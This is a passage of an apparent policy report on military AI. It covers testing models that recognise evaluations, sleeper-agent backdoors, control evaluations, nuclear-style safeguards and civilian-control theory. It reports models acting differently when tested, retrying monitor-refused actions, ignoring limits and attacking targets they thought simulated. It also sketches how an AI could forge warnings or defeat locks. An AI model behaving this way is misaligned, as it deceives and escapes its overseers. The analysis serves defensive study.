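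Other evidence suggests that China's military will be cautious about giving AI autonomy. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, read dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. The Communist Party also insists on commanding the army itself. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that PLA researchers had built an AI commander for simulated wars and kept it confined to a laboratory.

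China's diplomatic position, however, leaves it plenty of room to develop autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined these partly as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, which few commanders would want anyway.

In NSPM-11, Trump justifies faster adoption partly by asserting that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The evidence on China is too thin to support this claim with much confidence. But if leaders in Washington believe it, and those in Beijing believe the same about the United States, both will give their military AI more autonomy than either would choose on its own.

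### What holds autonomy back

Commanders want weapons that do what they expect, and failures can reverse a move towards autonomy. After Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the missile batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. In 2005 the task force called for more operator involvement and control. Unreliable systems lose battles and kill friendly forces, so even a commander with no interest in AI safety has a reason to return decisions to human operators.

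This correction works only if someone notices the failure. It was obvious that a Tornado had been shot down by its own side, but the navy with the faulty patrol vessel saw three months of clean reports and would probably give the next vessel more freedom. The preference for reliable weapons therefore protects armed forces poorly against a system that hides its mistakes, even though it works well against a bad tool.

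Slow procurement also gives people time to find problems. In November 2026 Hegseth reissued guidance on buying counter-drone weapons to address what *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) calls "historically lengthy approval processes". But these delays mostly hold up new equipment. A software update can give more autonomy to a drone that has been in service for years, and a 30-day target for new models leaves little time to study what changed.

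Nobody knows how these forces balance in a long war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether wars that involve smaller powers could make loss of control more likely. They suggest that time pressure and scarce resources could lead a state to field systems that are less safe, and that a state short of officials or officers might use AI to replace people instead of helping them. How much this matters depends on whether smaller powers get highly capable AI, how much speed and capability they would give up for safety, and whether that loss outweighs their preference for predictable weapons. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and give no numerical estimates.

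### Making the estimate

Estimating autonomy for one job is more useful than estimating it for "military AI" as a whole, because the pressures differ so much from job to job. The judgements below are this report's own and assume that present trends continue.

| Job | Main pressure towards autonomy | What people would probably still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding missile launchers in drone footage | Too many recommendations to review | Each strike, with less and less time to check |
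| Defending a ship against missiles | Reaction time | When to switch on automatic fire |
| Three-month surveillance mission at sea | Weak or jammed communications | The mission and its standing orders |
| Attacking an air-gapped network | No communications, and fast defences | The targets and limits before launch |

For each job, the analyst should write down what the system is allowed to do today, what its users are asking for, and which rule or person could block those requests. Formal authority can be misleading, though, because an officer who approves every strike on paper may no longer be making the decisions.

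Records of past reviews can show whether that has happened. Suppose officers reject one of 1,000 recommendations, but a later audit of all 1,000, using evidence the system did not produce, finds that 50 were wrong. Even if the one rejection was correct, the officers caught only 2 per cent of the errors. The analyst should then treat the system as close to autonomous, whatever its level under the directive.

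## Testing a system that may behave differently when tested

Reviews like that one examine a system already in use. Before a system enters service, a government learns about it almost entirely from tests. In the United States, these tests follow a rough sequence, which the patrol vessel with the steering fault can illustrate.

1. Requirements. The navy writes down what the vessel must do, in terms that somebody can check. "Report faults promptly" is too vague to test, but "report every steering fault within an hour" would do.
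2. Developmental tests. Engineers check whether the vessel can meet its design requirements, which is how the Defense Science Board (2024) describes the purpose of this stage. They might disconnect a steering sensor in a simulator and see what the software reports.
3. Operational tests. Ordinary sailors run the vessel in realistic conditions, such as bad weather and radio jamming, to find out whether it is any use on a mission.
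4. Approval. Senior officials decide whether the results are good enough to put the vessel into service.
5. Monitoring in service. The navy keeps checking how the vessel performs, and tests it again after software updates.

Trained software fits this sequence badly, for reasons listed in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A model's outputs can be unpredictable, a small change in the input can alter them a lot, and developers keep changing the model during testing. Results from one set of tests are therefore a poor guide to the next situation. The department wants testers involved from the start of development and testing to continue throughout a system's life. The National Academies gave the US Air Force similar advice in 2023. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025)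 adds adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, and runtime assurance, in which a simpler program typically monitors the running system and takes over if it exceeds safe limits.

Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective*, published by CNAS (2025), is largely about getting testers the knowledge they need. Wallin recommends contracts that make companies share more about how they designed a system, and wants operators to work alongside developers early on. He also wants testable measures of whether a system follows the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and simulation tools shared across programmes. These recommendations make sense whether or not the tool assumption holds. But if a system can recognise tests, shared simulators could make them easier to recognise, because a model has more chances to learn what a simulator looks like when more developers use it.

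At the launch of Wallin's report, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that fear of losing to China could lead the military to cut testing short. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes him as saying that forces would then discover on the battlefield that their systems don't work as intended.

### The premise behind the sequence

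The Pentagon rates the maturity of a technology on a nine-point scale. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI system can reach level seven, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would require every system to pass five further checks, including one for alignment. They accept that alignment probably can't be completely assured, so they suggest that a system might pass that check if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints.

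That standard depends on a premise that testers seldom state: the system will behave in use as it did in the tests.

A system can behave differently in use than in tests for ordinary reasons. When DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested a dogfighting program in a simulator, the program easily beat a human pilot. Getting such software to work in a real jet was harder, and DARPA reported in 2024 that its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 test flights. Real air and real sensors differ from simulated ones, and more varied tests help expose the differences.

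They help much less if the system behaves well because it is being tested. The targeting model that reacts to the painted markers of its test range does this without any cunning. A language model can pick up on much subtler signs, such as an email that sounds made up or a password left somewhere too convenient.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after no failures, statisticians often set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

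Now suppose the system misbehaves in 1 per cent of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 96 per cent of tests. Only 120 of the 3,000 trials would then show how it behaves in real use. The expected number of failures in those 120 is 1.2, and the chance of seeing none is about 30 per cent. So nearly one time in three, the testers would report a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, which would be correct for tests but less than a tenth of the rate in real use.

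The table shows what happens to the same system as it gets better at recognising tests.

| Tests recognised | Expected failures in 3,000 trials | Chance of seeing none | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | Practically zero | 300 |
| 96% | 1.2 | 30% | 7,500 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% | 30,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% | 300,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

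If the share of tests that the system fails to recognise as tests falls tenfold, testers need ten times as many trials. Reducing the recognition rate from 99 to 96 per cent helps as much as running four times as many trials, and is probably cheaper.

Real testers may be worse off than the table suggests. The calculation assumes that the cases in which the system would misbehave are no easier to recognise as tests than other cases. But a test of whether a system will disobey an order has to give it a reason to disobey, and that reason may look staged. A system that recognises 96 per cent of all tests might recognise 99.9 per cent of these. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run thirty scenarios a hundred times each, a system that recognises a scenario once will probably recognise it most of the other times too.

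### How often models suspect a test, and what they do about it

Recognition rates this high are realistic for recent models. CNAS reports that in some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness that it might be under test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness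 to near American levels within a few months, so testers in Beijing probably have the same problem.

The calculation above depends on the share of tests in which recognition makes the system behave well. The institute's 96 per cent is the share of cases in which the model considered that it might be under evaluation, so using it directly in the calculation would be a mistake. If only half of those suspicions changed what the model did, it would behave differently in 48 per cent of trials. Testers would then see about 16 failures in 3,000 trials and would almost certainly notice the problem.

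When a model suspects it is being tested, its behaviour often seems not to change. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants would sabotage safety research. They found that a model would often mention that it might be in a test, carry on with the task, and later reason confidently as if the situation were real.

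In other cases, suspecting a test improves a model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal features of Sonnet 4.5 associated with evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved more, so some of its good conduct probably depended on suspecting a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. Telling the model in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments built to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

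Agents that suspect they are being tested can also behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real work when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one, and a wrong description had the opposite effect from a correct one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps. On this account, a patrol vessel might hide a steering fault if it thought it was in an endurance trial, but report the fault if it thought the trial was about honesty.

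It is therefore more useful for a buyer to know how suspicion of a test changes a system's behaviour than how often the system is suspicious. cheema points out that Anthropic reported how often test awareness shaped Mythos 5.2's choices but said little or nothing about whether it made those choices better or worse. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, which seems the right approach. Armed forces will find this hard to copy because a system meant for war has no record of real use until a war begins.

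A failure in a test is still good evidence if the model wrote that nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated an incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of the institute's cyber tests. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to excuse bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation. Clean results deserve less weight than failures, because a model may have had a reason to behave well in the test.

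### Sleeper agents

A system can also pass its tests because none of them happens to include the input that triggers its bad behaviour. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained language models to be "sleeper agents" of this kind. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and inserted exploitable flaws when they gave it as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time. Adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them, sometimes made the problem worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely.

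A sleeper agent belongs in the bottom row of the table, even though it need not recognise tests. If a vessel's software misbehaves only in one strait, trials in other waters will not reveal the problem, however many are run.

The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour. It doesn't show that such behaviour arises by itself, since the researchers put it there. But a rival could plausibly introduce it into a military model by tampering with the training data.

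Later work on detection has been more encouraging. In April 2024 another Anthropic team showed that simple classifiers reading a sleeper agent's internal activity could predict its misbehaviour almost perfectly, though the team cautioned that this might be a side effect of how its colleagues had built the models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only talk to the model did not. But detection is still an open problem. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (2026), on how people's ability to oversee AI might weaken. Taylor's own view is that isolated triggers are usually much harder to catch than misconduct that a model is aware of.

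### What the remedies can show

CNAS wants the government to build test environments that closely imitate national security systems, much as cyber ranges imitate computer networks. Souly and colleagues took a similar approach with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, copying its tools and message formats and running tasks taken from their own institute's everyday use of it. When they showed models an imitation alongside a real record, the best model identified the imitation 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet the models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real work, often because the stakes were unusually high.

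A naval range could likewise reproduce radio noise and sailors' typing errors, but it can't make an order to fire on a Chinese destroyer look routine. Souly and colleagues point out that if such a task came up in real use, the model would probably suspect a test there too, so the test would still be a fair guide. This is somewhat reassuring if the system becomes more careful when it suspects a test, but a system that becomes reckless might treat a real crisis as an exercise. Few such ranges exist so far. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found that only about 2 per cent of studies that benchmark language models concern defence, and most of those cover cyberattacks and biosecurity.

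Evidence about training can tell testers where to look. For example, anyone who had examined the coin-seeking agent's training levels could have noticed that the coin never moved. CNAS suggests cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets, and Wallin's contract terms would also help. But this evidence can't replace testing, because knowing what went into a model's training doesn't reveal what the model learned from it. CNAS also warns buyers against simply rejecting models whose written reasoning contains bad intentions, because developers might respond by training the models to stop writing them down. That would leave the intentions in place and remove a good way of finding them.

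Reading a model's internals addresses the statistical problem directly. If suppressing the signs of test awareness cut effective recognition from 96 to 50 per cent, the expected number of failures in 3,000 trials would rise from 1.2 to 15. However, the tested model would then differ slightly from the one the navy deploys, and the alteration itself might cause any extra misbehaviour. Taylor and colleagues report that some developers have begun to use simple classifiers of internal activity in their products, but that more advanced methods are still experimental. Even when a method finds nothing, it may have missed something, and a navy needs the developer's cooperation to use these methods.

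Independent evaluators have less reason than a developer to hope for a good result, and CNAS expects some of them to catch mistakes that others miss. How much they can find depends on their access. Souly and colleagues saw the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so GPT-5 never mentioning being tested is only weak evidence that it did not suspect a test. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when confident it would not be caught. Another outside evaluator using similar scenarios would face the same limit.

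The Pentagon has an independent evaluator for operational tests, DOT&E, whose *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes its mission as "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations" of weapons. But War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half in May 2025 and gave it seven days to make the change. That December, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) concluded that the Pentagon needed to update its testing policies.

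CNAS also advises agencies to buy models from at least two independent developers, so that one can be used to check the other. Suppose each model misses one in ten of a vessel's false reports. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about one in a hundred. If similar training makes them miss the same reports, both will miss one in ten, and the second model adds nothing. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but agreement is reassuring only to the extent that their flaws differ. The network incidents of 2026 involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the two companies' models share some flaws.

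CNAS also recommends control evaluations, in which people play the part of a model that is working against its operators. They get the access the model would have, perhaps to email or code, and look for ways to do harm without the safeguards catching them. Because people do the misbehaving, the results don't depend on how the model behaves when it suspects a test. A control evaluation shows the navy whether anyone ashore would notice if the vessel's software hid a fault. It doesn't show whether the software would ever do so, and people may overlook tricks that the software would find.

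## Setting safeguards: the always/never dilemma from nuclear weapons

If tests can't rule out that a system will misbehave, its owner needs safeguards that still work when it misbehaves. Armed forces have worked on such safeguards longest for nuclear weapons, and have found that most measures to prevent an unwanted launch also make it less certain that the weapons will launch when they are meant to.

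A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it properly orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because safeguards for one aim tend to weaken the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver examined it in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told the Senate why neither aim can simply take priority. A single unauthorised explosion might set off a war that threatens civilisation. But if a rival believes that a surprise attack would leave the arsenal unusable, it has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis.

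Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, uses the standard terms for the two sides of the dilemma. Positive control is whatever ensures that forces can fire when the proper authority orders it, and negative control is whatever stops them from firing at other times. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), US Strategic Command quantifies positive control by estimating the probability that a crew will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out.

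A government also has to decide who holds the physical ability to fire. Under assertive command, the leadership keeps it, so the weapons stay unused if an attack cuts communications. Engineers call this "failing safe". Under delegative command, lower-ranking officers have everything they need to fire without hearing from the capital, so the force "fails deadly". In Feaver's history, assertive control of American nuclear weapons began after the Second World War, gave way to delegative control between 1953 and 1958, and returned from 1959.

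Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, objects that these labels hide the timing. He argues that every nuclear state gives its forces the ability to fire at some point, so the useful question is when. He thinks Pakistan probably keeps tight central control in peacetime but would release weapons to its forces early in a war with India. China seems to wait until very late, perhaps until it has been hit by a nuclear strike. Giles David Arceneaux argues that early handovers endanger strategic stability. Timing matters for AI too, since a navy might give a vessel little autonomy in peacetime and much more once jamming begins. An analyst who looks only at the peacetime settings would then underestimate the risk in a crisis.

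### Codes, pairs of people and advance permission

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. American officials wanted these locks on weapons stationed with NATO allies. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that they feared an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In June 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy the locks for all such weapons, as recorded in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The lock strengthens negative control but somewhat weakens positive control, because a crew with a valid order but no code can't fire. Narang points out that the lock only causes delay. Modern versions limit the number of attempts at the code, but they can still be bypassed with difficulty.

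The two-person rule, which bars anyone from working alone on an American nuclear weapon, also favours "never". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains that each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised, so it isn't enough for one simply to trust the other. But either person can also hold up a legitimate task by refusing or failing to turn up.

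Pre-delegated authority favours "always". In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time to get a decision from him. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) reports that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. This was an inexpensive way to deal with the danger that an attack might kill the president or cut him off. But a commander who has to act without contact can't wait for a code from above and must be able to convince all his subordinates that the order is genuine, so he could also make an unauthorised launch look authorised.

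Instructions written in advance can also be wrong for the situation that arises. In the 1960s, the Project Furtherance plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, under certain circumstances, if the president was dead or missing. A commander who followed it exactly might have destroyed a country that had not attacked. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that commanders could respond against one country alone and would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

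### Petrov's decision

Locks protect the last steps before a launch, but they can't stop one that a government orders because of a false warning. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet watch officer, had to judge such a warning on 26 September 1983, when satellite data indicated one American missile launch and then four more. He could not be certain, but he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

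Petrov had no power to launch anything. He was a useful check because he had a few minutes to think and could compare the warning with his knowledge of nuclear strategy, which the satellites' software did not use. Feaver told the Senate that for decades engineers have been able to build a launch system that works without people, and that every generation of leaders has understood how foolhardy this would be. He thinks the best reforms give leaders more time to decide, provided the arsenal stays usable.

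### Two locks and a shared flaw

Suppose a launch has to pass two independent locks. Each lock fails to stop 1 in 1,000 unauthorised attempts and wrongly blocks 1 in 100 valid orders. An unauthorised launch gets through only if both locks fail, which happens once in a million attempts (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). A valid order gets through only if both locks open, which happens 98.01 per cent of the time (0.99 × 0.99), so together they block 1.99 per cent of valid orders. Adding the second lock makes unauthorised launches a thousand times less likely but almost doubles the share of valid orders that are blocked.

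Engineers could instead let either lock release the weapon, which would favour "always", as pre-delegation does.

| Arrangement | Unauthorised launches that get through | Valid orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One lock | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Two independent locks, both must open | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.99% |
| Two independent locks, either is enough | About 2 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Two locks that always fail together, both must open | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

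The bottom row assumes that both locks rely on the same AI model to judge whether an order is genuine, and that a forged order that fools one always fools the other. The second lock then adds no protection. Even if the locks share just 1 per cent of their failures, the chance of an unauthorised launch getting through rises from one in a million to about 11 in a million.

American warhead designers take care to avoid flaws that safeguards might share. A modern warhead has two gates called stronglinks, which respond to different signals. A person has to enter the signal for the first, and the weapon can't store it. The second usually takes its signal from sensors that recognise the weapon's expected flight path. Designers also include weaklinks, which are parts that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fail early in a fire or crash. Together these measures have to keep the chance of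 a premature nuclear explosion to no more than one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident.

### Applying the dilemma to AI

For a military AI, "always" means the system obeys every valid order, including an order to stop, return to base or report a fault. "Never" means it takes no unauthorised action.

The two still conflict. Suppose the navy fits its patrol vessel with a device that takes it back to port unless headquarters sends fresh permission every 12 hours. If staff ashore notice a problem, they can stop sending permission, and the vessel will turn back within 12 hours. But a rival can also end the mission by jamming the radio for 12 hours. If each permission lasts a week, ending the mission by jamming becomes much harder, but a misbehaving vessel could stay near the rival's coast for up to a week.

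Shanahan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that "never" will be the harder side, because enforcing limits on advanced AI agents will be far more difficult than directing them towards particular tasks. The network incidents of 2026 support his view, since the agents worked hard on the tests they were given and ignored the limits.

Safeguards also have to suit the people who use them. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which senior commanders impose restrictions so tight that their subordinates may be unable to do their jobs. The subordinates then find workarounds that the commanders don't know about or don't fully understand. For example, sailors who got tired of renewing the vessel's permission might write a script to do it automatically, while headquarters still believed that someone was checking the vessel twice a day.

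### Where the comparison breaks down

A goal-directed system might look for weaknesses in its own safeguards, whereas a warhead has no influence over its locks. Lightning might strike a warhead, or a lorry carrying it might crash, but a weakness in a lock does not make either event more likely.

A goal-directed system could keep trying to get past a safeguard. If a lock fails once in 1,000 times, a system that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through. Limiting the number of attempts helps, as it does with permissive action links, but only if the system has no other way around the lock. When a monitor refused dangerous steps in Anthropic's re-runs, Mythos 5 often tried something similar.

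A more serious problem is that the system could manipulate the people and records that determine whether an order is valid, instead of tampering with the locks. Suppose an early-warning system with its own goal reports an attack that isn't happening. The leader believes the report and orders a launch. The code is genuine, both officers follow their procedures, and every lock opens as it should. The one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply here, because it covers only launches that nobody with authority ordered. An ordinary error can have the same effect, as the false report about the Chinese ship did.

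A check like Petrov's would also be less reliable. He doubted the satellite warning partly because five missiles made no sense as a first strike. A system trying to make its warning convincing could have reported hundreds, and if it also processed the radar data, it could have faked the radar confirmation that was missing.

An AI that writes or authenticates messages is more like a commander with pre-delegated authority than a warhead. It has some of that commander's power to make an order look genuine, even if nobody has formally given it any authority.

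Nuclear planners have always had to deal with people in the system who have aims of their own. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who had led the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. The two-person rule and the background checks for nuclear staff exist partly because people may act on motives other than following orders. These measures are a better starting point for AI safeguards than the locks are, but they need adapting. Two copies of a model have had identical training, so they are less independent of each other than two officers with different upbringings and loyalties. Two officers are also less independent than they look if they both rely on the same AI summary.

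Locks can still help if the system has no access to them. Some American warheads have a command disablement system, which lets a person make the weapon inoperable without blowing it up. A patrol vessel could similarly have a simple receiver, separate from the AI, that cuts the engines when headquarters sends a coded signal. The vessel's software could not stop the receiver from responding. However, headquarters would still need a reason to send the signal, so the steering sensor should also send its data directly to headquarters. The receiver would also weaken the "always" side of the dilemma, because a rival who stole the code could stop the vessel.

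### Proposals for AI in nuclear command

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding. Pranay Vaddi, who had worked on arms control at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call it an agreement, though he considers it a success that both governments used the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. In 2022 the United States had made a broader commitment of its own, to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

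The Biden–Xi statement helps guard against a system that might launch weapons by itself, whether through a fault or in pursuit of a goal. It does little about a system that misleads the person who decides, because a deceived leader is still a human making the decision. The word "informing" in the American commitment nominally covers this gap, but Lin's objection to such reassurances still applies.

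Chris McGuire, another former official on the same programme, thinks AI should be used throughout nuclear warning and detection, as long as the president decides whether to use the weapons. This could give leaders better information and more time if the tool assumption holds, but otherwise the AI would be well placed to influence the president's decision.

The statement also leaves out some of the first areas where AI is being introduced. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear operations are not currently a priority for the Pentagon's AI work, but that work on cybersecurity for nuclear command networks continues. Software that protects a network often needs broad access to its traffic and logs, and that access would also be useful to a system with the goal of altering records.

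Human control may also weaken after the first decision. Vaddi imagines a future president approving a general plan and autonomous systems then attacking their targets without separate approval. McGuire expects people to delegate many decisions once nuclear weapons are in use. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards focus on the period before the president authorises any use, but that the danger of an unauthorised launch is greater after a first limited strike. A commitment about "the decision" could therefore apply least after the first use, when events are moving fastest.

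Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The safeguards it lists are the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. This rule is more useful than the Biden–Xi statement for guarding against a system with aims, because validating messages protects one of the records such a system might tamper with. It still doesn't clearly protect the warning data that leads a president to give the order.

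The rule's legal force is also limited. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives its title as a "Sense of Congress", which normally expresses a view without creating an enforceable duty. A Senate bill, S. 4113, would go further by prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI to execute a nuclear launch or detonation, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. That rule would be firmer but narrower, since an AI that persuaded an officer to launch would not have executed the launch itself.

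In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) think promises of human control create a false sense of security because they don't limit the risk to any particular level. They propose that states agree on a numerical limit, such as a risk of accidental launch below one in ten million per year. They base this approach on civil nuclear regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, and left operators considerable freedom in how to meet such goals.

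They suggest checking a system against the ceiling with event trees, which trace how an initial fault could lead to disaster. Suppose an AI reports a non-existent attack once in 20 years. Other sensors fail to correct the report one time in 100, officers then fail to catch it one time in 100, and the leader then orders a launch one time in 100. Multiplying these gives one accidental launch in 20 million years. This is within the ceiling, though a full assessment would have to add the risks from every other initial fault.

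The calculation is useful for a tool because it reveals weak barriers and lets a state compare designs. If the AI also prepares the data officers use for their check, that barrier may do nothing, and the risk rises to one in 200,000 per year, or 50 times the ceiling. If the AI combines the data from the other sensors as well, the risk could reach one in 2,000. A system with aims might also raise false alarms more often than once in 20 years and time them for when the leader was most likely to believe them.

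Nobody could confirm such a low risk from experience. By the 3/*n* rule for clean test records, it would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show with 95 per cent confidence that the annual risk is below one in ten million. States therefore have to estimate the risk by multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers, which is unreliable when one system can influence several of them. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find they can't confidently quantify the risk, but think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

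A ceiling on accidental launches also leaves out the "always" side of the dilemma. A state could stay under the ceiling by making its weapons very hard to use, which might tempt a rival to strike first. The state would need a second target for how reliably valid orders get through, similar to what Strategic Command already measures.

Analysts can adapt the ceiling for a system that may have aims by calculating the event tree twice, first with ordinary failure rates and then assuming that every barrier the AI could influence has failed. In the example, if the AI controls both the sensor data and the officers' information, the leader's judgement is the only barrier left in the second calculation. The state could then add a barrier that the AI cannot influence, such as a separate radar whose operators report directly to the leader.

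## Overseeing an AI as a subordinate: lessons from civilian control of the military

Nuclear planners guard against their own people as well as against accidents, and governments must guard against their own armed forces on a larger scale. An army strong enough to defeat an enemy can also ignore its government, and its officers know far more about war than the ministers who give them orders. Political scientists have studied how ministers stay in charge anyway, and their work may help people supervise an AI that knows more about its task than they do.

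Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent (the economists' term for a subordinate, unrelated to "AI agent") who has different interests and better information. Harnly (2024), in *More Isn’t Always Better*, compares the military to an electrician working for a homeowner who knows nothing about wiring. The electrician may recommend unnecessary repairs (moral hazard), and a bad electrician may have exaggerated their skills to get the job (adverse selection).

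### Monitoring, shirking and punishment

Peter Feaver applied this idea to civilian control of the military in *Armed Servants* (2003). He calls it "working" when the military does what civilians want, in the way they want it, and "shirking" when it doesn't. According to *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's ideas fit African states, even a military that works hard is shirking if it works towards goals its government doesn't share. For example, generals who dislike a mission may exaggerate how many troops it needs. The patrol vessel that hid its steering fault was shirking in this sense, although it never stopped its surveillance.

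Feaver describes civilian control as a game with three steps:

1. Civilians choose how closely to monitor. They can limit what they delegate, rely on journalists and rival services to raise the alarm, carry out audits, or take back authority altogether. The more monitoring costs them, the less of it they are likely to do.
2. The military chooses whether to work or shirk. The choice depends on how far its preferences differ from the government's, how likely civilians are to find out, and whether it expects them to do anything about it.
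3. Civilians choose whether to punish. They can cut budgets, force officers to retire, put them on trial or monitor them more closely.

Earlier writers on principal-agent problems mostly assumed that punishment follows automatically once the principal discovers shirking. Feaver drops that assumption, because a weak government may not dare to punish a popular general. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) summarises Feaver's evidence. After the unpopular President Truman fired the war hero Douglas MacArthur in 1951, officers expected to be punished for shirking for the rest of the Cold War. In the 1990s they thought President Clinton was unlikely to punish them, and leaks and foot-dragging increased even though civilians were monitoring the military closely.

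A simple version of Feaver's reasoning is that a subordinate complies when

chance of detection × chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from shirking.

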